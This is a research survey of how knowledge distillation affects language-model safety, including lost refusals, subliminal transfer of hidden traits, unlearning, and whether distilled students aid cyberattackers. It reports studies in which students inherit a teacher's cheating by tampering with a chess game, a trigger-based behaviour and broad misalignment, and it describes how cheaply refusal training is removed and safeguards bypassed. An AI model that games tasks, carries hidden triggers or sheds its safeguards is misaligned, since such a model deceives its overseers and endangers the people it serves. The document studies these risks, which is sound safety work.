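The clearest evidence that students lose refusals comes from *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* by Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026). They distilled three assistants with 2 or 3 billion parameters, each from a larger model of the same family. They trained the students on 15,000 harmless instructions, using both reference answers and the teachers' probabilities. All the teachers and students had already had safety training.

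The researchers also trained two versions of each student, one with a chat template and one without. A chat template is the set of markers that normally shows an assistant where the user's turn ends and its own begins. The researchers tested both versions with the template. The table gives attack success rates, the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies, on two sets of requests.

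| Student | Test | Before distillation | Distilled with markers | Distilled without markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| | HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| | HarmBench | 11.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| | HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

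With the markers, all three students became less safe on both tests, and Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose by 35 points. The teachers seem to account for only part of the decline in safety. When the researchers fine-tuned the students on the reference answers alone, without a teacher, Gemma reached 53.2% on SORRY-Bench and Qwen reached 31.9% on HarmBench, both slightly worse than after distillation. Only Llama on HarmBench did much worse with a teacher (39.8%) than without one (22.5%).

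Budathoki and colleagues suspect that models come to associate the markers with the decision whether to refuse, and that thousands of harmless conversations in the same format then teach the student to always follow the markers with a helpful answer. Measurements inside the models fit this account. Earlier research had found that assistants represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests along a particular direction in their internal activity. Training without markers left this "refusal direction" almost unchanged, with a similarity to the original of 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. After training with markers, the similarity fell to between 0.53 and 0.75.

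Leaving out the markers during training is therefore an easy but incomplete mitigation. The attack success rate against Llama on HarmBench still more than doubled, and the students learned less of what they were taught. Training on an even mix of the two formats left Gemma at 38.9% on SORRY-Bench. The protection also depends on the format of the test. When the researchers left the markers out of the test as well, the Gemma student trained without them complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 19.9% for the original model.

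### Training on a safe teacher's refusals

Adding refusals to the training data can make students less safe, which is unexpected if students lose refusals because the data contain none. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, when they fine-tuned three assistants on the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They tested on a separate set of 3,150 prompts, also in ten languages, of which the teacher answered only 3.1% unsafely.

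| Student | Before distillation | Trained on all of o1-mini's replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The rise in unsafe answers for Llama was small enough to be chance, but the other two rises were not. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points. The effect varied by language. Qwen's unsafe answers rose most in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as a group, while Llama became about 3 points safer in Swahili and Javanese, neither of which was in the training data.

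Zhang and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that o1-mini did not always refuse plainly. About a third of its replies were careful answers on the edge of a dangerous subject, such as a discussion of a controversial historical event or a verdict on which of several replies was the safe one. A strong model can judge how far to go in such answers, but a small student that copies them may learn mainly to engage with the request. The second cause is that the student may copy and magnify the teacher's mistakes, the 3.1%. The third is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases earlier learning. All three students also got worse at school mathematics, with Qwen falling from 92.1% to 87.5%.

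The researchers regard forgetting as the most important of these causes, but the result of their own mitigation supports the first more. When they removed the borderline replies and trained only on simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start and the damage to Gemma was much smaller, though the losses in mathematics remained. If forgetting had caused most of the safety loss, removing those replies should not have helped so much.

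A related problem affects reasoning models. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained students on safe responses from DeepSeek-R1, along with their reasoning traces, but the students still produced harmful answers. In many of the traces, R1 either failed to identify the request as dangerous or identified the danger and explored the subject anyway. A student learns from the whole trace, including the reasoning before the teacher declines. Discarding every sample with a risky pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data, so the researchers looked for ways to make R1 avoid these patterns when generating the traces.

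Matching a teacher's probabilities damaged students' safety about 50% more than training on its text, according to an anonymous paper that was under review when Zhang and colleagues cited it. Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilities to convey the teacher's caution better than text does. The anonymous paper also found that the students became less certain of their words when they faced harmful requests. Probabilities are a stronger training signal, so they probably move the student further in whatever direction the training material leads. If the material includes little about refusing, this may well weaken the student's own tendency to refuse.

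### Traits hidden in unrelated data

So far, the student has learned only from what its training material shows. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an exception, which they called subliminal learning. As *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes it, a typical experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers give a teacher some trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
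2. They ask the teacher to do something unrelated, such as continuing lists of numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student on the lists.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often after training only on the teacher's numbers. The trait apparently makes slight changes to which numbers the teacher chooses, and these changes mean nothing to a human reader. Earlier research traced the effect to a few positions where a teacher with the trait would choose a different token from a model without it.

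The effect is most consistent when teacher and student share a base model. Two models with nearly the same parameters presumably connect numbers and animals in the same accidental ways, so a student that learns the teacher's number patterns also picks up its animal preference. In the original experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Later studies found that more than simple preferences can pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher so that it cheated in a chess task that a model could win only by tampering with the game. A student trained on number lists from this teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without that training. Another teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on number lists that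 contained no names or French, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names.

Skills also passed from teacher to student, though incompletely. A teacher trained to count letters scored 95.2% on that task, and a student trained only on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions improved from 27.3% to 59.8%. The student learned a harder task, predicting the outputs of a randomly generated neural network, to a useful degree only when it was trained to match the teacher's probabilities.

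*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) studies AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. It reports that a student picked up a teacher's preference for an unsafe action from records of safe tasks, even though the researchers had filtered out every keyword connected with that action. The usual precaution of checking the training data for dangerous content would therefore not have caught the problem.

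### How much of a teacher's damage carries over

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (June 2026), König, Kazmi and colleagues measured how much of a teacher's loss of refusal behavior passes to its student. They weakened the safety of two 7-billion-parameter teachers to different degrees, had them answer harmless questions, and trained students of the same model family on about 1,000 of the answers. They compared the rise in each student's attack success rate with the rise in its teacher's.

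With Qwen2.5, the students picked up more damage as the teacher got worse. The most damaged teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests and its student with 60%, so about 61% of the damage carried over. With Llama 2, the students stayed safe until the teacher was badly compromised, and then picked up 25% to 32% of the damage. Each figure is based on 100 test requests.

Students of the undamaged teachers barely changed, complying with 2% and 6% of the harmful requests, compared with 1% and 4% for their teachers. So distillation on harmless answers does not always weaken refusals much. These students may have kept their refusals because they trained on few examples, written in a style close to their own.

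Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that subliminal learning reliably passes traits from teacher to student. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the strength of subliminal learning depended heavily on the number of added parameters. It weakened with too few or too many, and vanished when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also weakened when the opening instruction in the test differed from the one used in training. In one case, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the training instruction, 19.9% under a different one and 12.9% with none, compared with 8.9% before training. They found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

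The other experiments do not settle the matter, because Dubiński and colleagues and König and colleagues also trained their students with LoRA or a variant of it. Whether hidden traits survive the full fine-tuning that a large company would use is still uncertain. (The ordinary loss of refusals does not depend on LoRA. When Zhang and colleagues retrained all of Gemma's parameters, its rate of unsafe answers rose to 19.8%, almost as high as with LoRA.)

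Subliminal learning probably matters little to someone who distils Claude or GPT into a Qwen or Llama model, because the teacher and student do not share a base model. The student is unlikely to pick up either hidden faults or the teacher's caution this way. The risk is greater for a company that distils its own models, and for anyone who downloads an altered copy of an open-weight model and uses it to teach another copy.

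### Whether good traits travel the same way

Misalignment can pass from teacher to student through harmless prompts, at least between related models. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned assistants with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give bad advice in one narrow area. This made them misaligned, meaning that they gave harmful or untruthful answers on many other subjects too. These models then taught copies of the original assistant on harmless prompts. The misalignment passed to the students, more strongly when they learned from the teacher's probabilities than when they trained on its text. This was true even in on-policy distillation, where the student wrote every word itself. The choice of prompts affected how much misalignment the students picked up, and the teacher determined where it showed most.

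The researchers also ran the process in reverse, and an aligned teacher restored a misaligned student. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) uses the same idea to repair a damaged model. The original, safe version teaches the damaged version how to respond to harmful requests. For ordinary tasks, the damaged version serves as its own teacher, so it keeps the skills it has gained since the original version.

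Both methods rely on a teacher closely related to the student. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with deliberate effort, a distiller can also transfer safety between model families. The teacher was SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers built safety into pretraining by rewriting dangerous web pages as safe explanations, refusals and educational articles. Models trained this way keep their refusals better under later fine-tuning, but SafeLM is weak at general tasks.

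The researchers had a student model, a standard model of the same size as SafeLM, answer prompts from SafeLM's safety material, and SafeLM scored the answers word by word. They then fine-tuned the student on school mathematics to test whether its safety would last. Its average attack success rate rose by 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 for the same model with only ordinary safety training. The student also kept most of its general ability, scoring 48.2% on average, compared with 27.4% for SafeLM. The method also worked on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, with an extra step to reconcile the different vocabularies.

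Shang and colleagues found that training on SafeLM's own answers worked less well than on-policy distillation. This may also help explain the failure with o1-mini, whose replies could not correct the students' own unsafe answers.

With on-policy methods, a student can learn to refuse harmful requests without copying its teacher's excessive caution. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student did not do the same. But according to *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026), a model that teaches itself to be safe may start to write worse in general, because the pressure to avoid unsafe answers also affects its other answers. A version guided by written principles, in which the teacher first went through SFT, balanced safety and helpfulness better on 12 benchmarks than RL or standard on-policy distillation.

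Text from another model can also improve safety. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), safety examples written by Qwen3-8B made one of R1's students 25.3% safer, but reasoning got worse whenever one model trained on another model's examples. Having each model write its own safe answers avoided this.

Students can also learn a teacher's reasoning about safety without applying it reliably. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) had such students answer each harmful request eight times. For many of the requests they had first answered unsafely, more than half of the eight answers were safe. A service could therefore generate several answers and choose the safest, but a user who can keep trying may eventually get an unsafe one.

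### Using distillation to remove a skill

A student doesn't learn what its teacher doesn't show, which can also be useful. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget a dangerous subject, which is called unlearning. The usual methods only suppress the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that distillation makes the forgetting last.

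In one experiment, researchers took a small model trained on English and Korean and suppressed its Korean. They then trained a new model, starting from random parameters, to match the suppressed model's probabilities. The new model learned English. When the researchers later tried to teach it Korean, it learned much more slowly than the suppressed model did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean.

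A second experiment shows why the fresh start matters. The researchers trained two students, the original bilingual model and one with random starting parameters, to match a teacher that had never been trained on Korean. Both ended up behaving almost exactly like the teacher, but the bilingual model quickly recovered its Korean when trained on some Korean text. The knowledge had stayed in its parameters without affecting its outputs. The other student had no Korean to recover, because matching outputs can only teach a student what those outputs contain.

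Training a new model takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the suppressed model's parameters and repairing the damage by distillation. More noise made the forgetting more durable, but the repair then took more computing. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60% to 80% as much computing.

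The gains were smaller for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model tested on questions about biological and cyber weapons. The model relearned the material more slowly, but it scored 4.9% lower on a general knowledge test, and some other methods had a similar tradeoff. The researchers think they trained it too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

A safeguard that truly removes a skill from a model survives distillation, because nobody can extract the missing skill from the model's answers. The student may still have learned the subject in its own pretraining, though, so the protection depends on which open-weight base models are available.

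The same principle underlies Redwood Research's idea of copying a model's abilities, but not its bad tendencies, into a fresh model. Subliminal learning complicates this plan because the cheapest student, the teacher's own base model, also picks up the teacher's hidden traits most readily. Askin and colleagues conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment and that clean data alone are not enough.

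### Safety as the distiller's choice

Students can therefore keep their refusals, learn new ones and even become safer than they were. But each successful method required deliberate effort from the distiller, who had to include harmful requests in the training data, select clear refusals or score the student's own replies, and then test the student again. In some cases, the safety training weakened the student's reasoning.

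Someone who distils only to gain a skill has no reason to take this trouble. The student then tends to lose some of the refusals it had and will probably gain few from the teacher. The third premise always holds for system safeguards. It usually holds for refusals because of how people choose their data, but a careful distiller can avoid this.

Accidental loss of safeguards is also seldom complete. Even the Gemma student that complied with 51.4% of SORRY-Bench requests declined almost half. This makes such a model an unreliable tool, so anyone who wants full compliance would have to remove the remaining refusals deliberately.

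## What a bad actor gains from an unguarded student

There is strong evidence for the fourth premise, that whoever holds a student model can remove the safety behaviour it still has. The fifth premise is that an unguarded student gives bad actors something they could not easily get otherwise. This is much harder to establish, because anyone can already download capable models that refuse very little.

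### What control of the parameters allows

A model's refusals come from the same parameters as its grammar and programming skill, not from a separate part. Training adjusts those parameters to fit whatever examples it is given, whether they teach the model to decline a request or fulfil it, so later training can reverse the developer's safety training. Research since 2023 has repeatedly found that refusal training in open-weight models is cheap to undo.

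Someone who has downloaded the model can also modify it as often as necessary, with no provider watching for abuse, and go back to the original copy when an attempt fails. People who fine-tune a model through a commercial service have less freedom, because the provider keeps the parameters and can check both the training examples and the result.

Removing a model's refusals helps a bad actor only if the model still works afterward. Anthropic tested this on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, released in August 2026. Anthropic's researchers produced a version with weaker refusals that could still do most of its normal tasks, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

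Many users won't need to change the model at all. GLM-5.3 refused none of the simulated cyberattacks that the security research firm Irregular asked it to carry out, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The previous version, GLM-5.2, also refused none of the tasks it was given by SaferAI, a nonprofit, which tested it on hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its tests, reports that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

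Removing a model's refusals only gives users access to the skills it already has. A model that never refuses but can't find security flaws is no help to a hacker until it is taught to find them. A stronger teacher model could teach it, even if that teacher would always refuse to help with an attack.

### How harmless answers carry a dangerous skill

Finding a security flaw takes much the same ability whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. Suppose a hospital asks a model to check the program that receives its patients' forms. The model reads the code, works out what the programmer assumed about the forms, looks for an input that would break the assumption, and runs a test to confirm that the program fails. Then it writes a repair. An attacker needs everything except the repair, and must then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. This can be difficult, but it draws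 on the same understanding of how the program works.

A distiller could collect thousands of harmless programming answers without asking for anything a careful teacher would refuse. The training set would contain no attacks for a filter to catch and few refusals for the student to learn from. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum expects people planning cyberattacks to focus on copying advanced coding skills. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* also warns that a student trained on many such answers may learn skills that apply to attacks.

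Attackers can even use a security fix to find the flaw it repairs. Firefox's developers publish some fixes before the updated browser reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that researchers there gave GLM-5.3 such fixes, and it turned them into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

The overlap is probably smaller when the danger lies in particular facts. OpenAI gives biology as a second example of a field where the same ability can help or harm. A student could become better at biological reasoning by training on harmless answers, but it could not learn a dangerous fact that the teacher never mentioned unless it could work the fact out. Students also copy methods more easily than scattered facts, so hacking is the clearer example of a skill that a student can learn from harmless answers.

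### What hidden reasoning adds

OpenAI has tested how much cyber skill a student gains from seeing a teacher's hidden reasoning. In an internal study described in November 2026, it used SFT to train versions of the same pretrained student on the teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and use of software tools that customers normally see. The other learned from the exact reasoning traces.

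After SFT, the student that had seen the exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests than the one that had learned from visible outputs. This advantage mostly disappeared after OpenAI trained both students further with RL. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student with the exact traces remained ahead only at the highest amount of computing that OpenAI tested. With less computing, the other student did better. These amounts refer to the computing the students could use while working on a task, not the computing used to train them, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

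OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning traces can limit the transfer of hacking ability. That is a fair conclusion for a patient attacker with money, who would let a model work on a valuable target for as long as it needed. For other attackers, the result suggests that training on visible outputs, followed by RL, may be enough. This may be because exact traces teach a student to reason at great length, which helps only when it has enough compute to finish. RL may also let a student trained on visible outputs develop a way of reasoning that suits it better than the teacher's.

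The study compared two students of the same teacher, so it measured what hidden reasoning adds to distillation. But the fifth premise depends on how a distilled student compares with the best model an attacker could have downloaded instead.

### If anyone can download a model, why distil one?

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits without human help. The company withheld it from the public and gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software first. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had made the debate about such restrictions irrelevant. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had just called on organisations to prepare for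 faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep AI's offensive abilities away from malicious users.

The same reasoning is the hardest objection to the fifth premise. An attacker who can download a model that is good at hacking, and retrain it if it refuses, has no obvious reason to buy thousands of answers from a closed model, train a student on them and hope the skill transfers. Distillation helps only if it supplies something a download doesn't. It could do so if the best closed models are well ahead of anything available to download, if a suitable open-weight model is too large for the attacker to use, or if the open-weight model's developer left the dangerous material out of its training.

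### What a download already offers

GLM-5.3 is the best-documented example of what attackers can get for free. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu AI held back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI, the US government centre that had tested DeepSeek-V4, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

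Anthropic and Irregular also compared it with closed models. The last two models in the table took separate tests that were not identical.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Building complete exploits for flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser (Anthropic) | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Taking full control of a program (Anthropic) | 4 of 100 tasks | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6: none |
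| Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks (Irregular) | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 |

GLM-5.3 was nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting flaws in Chrome, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to be far better at long attacks whose steps depend on earlier ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, also struggled with long attacks in an evaluation by the American and British governments. CAISI reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

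Some of GLM-5.3's test results may overstate its skill. When Irregular inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked the model to find them, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the firm examined. A model that remembers the original program can look for what has changed, but that won't help it find a flaw that was there all along. GLM-5.3 doesn't depend entirely on memory, though. Kumari reports that when Anthropic's researchers used it, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser's software and combined them into a working exploit.

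Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3 and may be inclined to stress its dangers. But CAISI and Irregular reached broadly similar conclusions about the model's abilities, and Zhipu AI was concerned enough to delay its own product.

### When the best teacher is closed

Distillation offers an attacker a way to get capabilities beyond GLM-5.3's before open-weight models reach them. How much sooner depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and estimates of that gap vary with the tests used.

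In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap in overall ability since January at four months. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI from October 2026. Earlier that year, Britain's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

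| Estimate | What it measures | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall ability | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, for GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The gap may not be wider in cybersecurity than elsewhere. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as good at cyber tasks as a closed model from February 2026 (about four months earlier), but only as good overall as one from December 2025 (about six months earlier).

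Distilling gives an attacker a shorter head start than the full lead closed models have over free ones, because distillation takes time too. Suppose that lead is six months, and a distiller needs two months to collect answers, train a student and test it. A free model as good as the teacher will then appear four months after the student is ready. If the student is weaker than its teacher, a free model will overtake it sooner. To stay ahead, the attacker has to repeat the process with each new teacher.

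A few months can still matter a great deal. The organisations that received Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software and could begin repairing them before attackers had a similar model. An attacker who had distilled Mythos early on could have exploited some of those flaws first. But Mythos was not on sale, so outsiders could not collect its answers. A developer that keeps its most dangerous model private, or strictly limits who may use it, also keeps distillers away from the skills an attacker would most like to copy, because they can learn only from the models it sells to the public.

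The objection is therefore weakest when a closed model is well ahead and available to paying customers. This is the case for many programming tasks today, and also for long cyberattacks if harmless programming work teaches a student enough of the necessary skill.

### When the open model is too large

An open-weight model may be too large for an attacker to run. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 750 gigabytes, so running it requires at least ten Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Retraining it takes more memory, because the training program has to store the adjustments as well as the parameters. A distiller could use the large model to teach a small one that runs on cheaper equipment.

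Few attackers would need to. Ten H100s cost about $30 an hour at the $3 rate used earlier, which anyone with a serious plan could afford. Developers also make their own small versions. Zhipu AI published one called GLM-5.3-Flash, and Anthropic's researchers gave it public information about two known flaws, including a recently disclosed one in Chrome. The model combined them into a working exploit. According to Kumari, the work took the model eight hours, required 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40 at Zhipu AI's prices.

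Distilling a small student makes more sense for an operation that needs to run many copies at once or cannot rely on rented computers. Such an operation would probably be a large, well-organised group that could afford the bigger model anyway.

### When a developer leaves dangerous material out

An open-weight developer can try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous skill. Retraining can't uncover a skill that isn't there, so this protection should be stronger than refusal training.

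For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had filtered out material relevant to biological threats. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge when fine-tuned on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. By their measure, this was more than ten times better than existing safeguards added after pretraining. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. And 300 million tokens is very little compared with a pretraining set, so a well-funded group could train for much longer.

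Filtering probably works less well against hacking, which depends more on method than on particular facts. A model can't easily reconstruct facts about a pathogen it has never read about, but if it has learned to write and debug complicated programs, it already has most of what it needs to find flaws in them. Removing that knowledge would make the model useless to its paying customers.

Distillation could in principle restore what a developer left out of a model, but its benefit to an attacker is limited for both biological weapons and hacking. A student can learn missing facts about biological weapons only from a teacher that has those facts and will provide them. The leading closed models have refusals and filters to prevent this, and if an open-weight model has the facts, an attacker can use it directly. For hacking, training on a strong teacher's harmless programming answers might well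 restore the missing skill, but an attacker could also choose another open-weight model.

The main weakness of filtering is that attackers can choose a different model. If nine developers remove dangerous material and a tenth, whose model is about as good, does not, attackers will use the tenth model. Filtering can work for years, but only until someone releases a capable open-weight model that includes the material.

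### Who would distil and who would download

People and organisations that might misuse a model differ greatly in money and skill. The judgements in the table are rough because even groups of the same kind can differ a lot.

| Actor | Money | Skill in training models | Base model | Likelier choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed laboratory | Millions of dollars or more | High | Its own or an open-weight one | Distil, and do its own research |
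| AI company | Millions of dollars or more | High | Usually its own | Distil, or refuse to on principle |
| Criminal group | Thousands of dollars, sometimes millions | Usually low | An open-weight one | Download |
| Individual | Tens to thousands of dollars | Usually low | An open-weight one | Download |

A state-backed laboratory has the strongest reasons to distil. Its hackers may face well-defended targets, where being a few months ahead makes a difference. It also needs secrecy. A military unit that planned an attack with Claude or ChatGPT would reveal its targets to an American company, whereas it can run a student on its own computers. The laboratory can also pay for millions of answers, pretrain a base model and continue with RL, which OpenAI's study suggests can make up for the lack of exact reasoning traces.

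A state can use models that others have distilled. CNAS (2026), an American national security think tank, notes that China's security services have adopted models from DeepSeek and other companies. A Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system based on DeepSeek. CNAS worries that models which match the hacking skills of Mythos or GPT-5.5 would help groups such as Volt Typhoon, which it says has placed itself inside American systems in advance. A state could also steal a closed model's parameters, which few others could manage, and so obtain the teacher itself.

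AI companies usually distil to compete, not to attack anyone. Zhu Wenjia, who is in charge of post-training at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, said in December 2026 that distillation is the easiest choice for a company that wants to release a strong model within months, according to IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏* (2026). ByteDance nevertheless decided against it. A few trillion tokens of good distilled data would quickly improve a model, but they would also hide whether the company's own pretraining was any good, and its researchers would learn less. Zhu also expects distillation to become less valuable as models do more of their reasoning in a form that people can't read. ByteDance has an interest in presenting its slower route as the better one, and Zhu admitted that the company is still clearly behind the leading laboratories.

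These drawbacks hardly apply to an attacker, who doesn't need to build a research team or invent the next generation of models. But an attacker also has less use for a broadly capable model, and so less reason to spend as much as a company would.

A criminal group could often afford a small distillation project. The answers DeepSeek used to train its R1 students would have cost about $100,000 at Claude's prices, which a successful ransomware gang could pay. But the gang would also need someone who could select the answers, train the student and test whether it can hack, and it would have to hide from a company that looks for distillation. Using GLM-5.3 takes none of this effort, and nobody at Zhipu AI can see what a downloaded copy is doing. Most gangs would do better to spend the $100,000 on running a free model for longer, or on about a hundred exploits at the price Epoch AI paid for its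 Firefox ones.

One possible exception is a gang that wants to attack specialised software that open-weight models understand poorly. It could distil a closed model's answers about that software alone, and distillation is cheapest and works best on such narrow tasks. The gang would still have to compare the result with what it could get by fine-tuning a free model on the software's public manuals and code.

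For most individuals, downloading a model is the only realistic choice. Someone with a little money can rent enough computing power to run a large model, or use a small version. Professional security researchers produced the $20.40 exploit, so a beginner would probably need more than 20 minutes, but wouldn't need a distilled model. Beginners are limited mainly by not knowing which targets to choose or what to do after breaking in. A somewhat stronger model might help with both, and they would get one soon enough by waiting for the next release.

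### For whom the fifth premise holds

The fifth premise holds directly for state-backed laboratories and the few other groups that can train models well, want a skill that only closed models have, and would benefit from getting it months early. It is weak for ordinary criminals and individuals, who can download models nearly as capable as any they could distil. It is also weaker for dangerous biological knowledge than for hacking, because harmless answers contain less of the knowledge an attacker would lack.

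Criminals and individuals can still benefit from distillation without doing any themselves. When a company distils a closed model and publishes the student's weights, everyone who downloads the student gets the copied skill for free. Even a company with no harmful aims can pass a closed model's abilities to people that model's developer had banned. How much they gain depends on how much of the open-weight models' ability came from distilling closed ones.

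## What is known about large-scale distillation of American models

Nearly all the direct evidence that Chinese companies distil closed American models comes from the American companies themselves. Their records show how many requests they received, which accounts sent them and what the requests contained. The companies infer who controlled the accounts from details such as payment methods. They also have to infer what the operators did with the answers, because any training took place on computers they can't see. Moonshot has denied one of the most prominent claims, and the Chinese government has called such accusations baseless.

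### The accusations of February 2026

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China, accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling ChatGPT's models over the previous year. According to OpenAI, Just Security reports, DeepSeek employees wrote programs to collect outputs from American models and found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. DeepSeek had not replied publicly when Liu wrote. In its earlier paper on R1, DeepSeek denied deliberately putting OpenAI's outputs into the pretraining data for DeepSeek-V3, but OpenAI's complaint isn't limited to pretraining.

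Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for their 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies went through resellers, which spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

| Company | Exchanges | What the requests sought | Evidence for the attribution |
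|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, replies that would pass Chinese censorship | Request data led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, data analysis, computer vision | Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use | Request data and infrastructure, plus timing that matched its product plans |

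Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions, and that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own services. Its post describes the evidence but doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it.

The evidence that the requests were used for training is strongest for MiniMax, because Anthropic noticed them before MiniMax had released the model it was training and could follow the project from data collection to launch. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that time, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The switch alone is weak evidence of training, since many ordinary customers also move to a new model on its first day.

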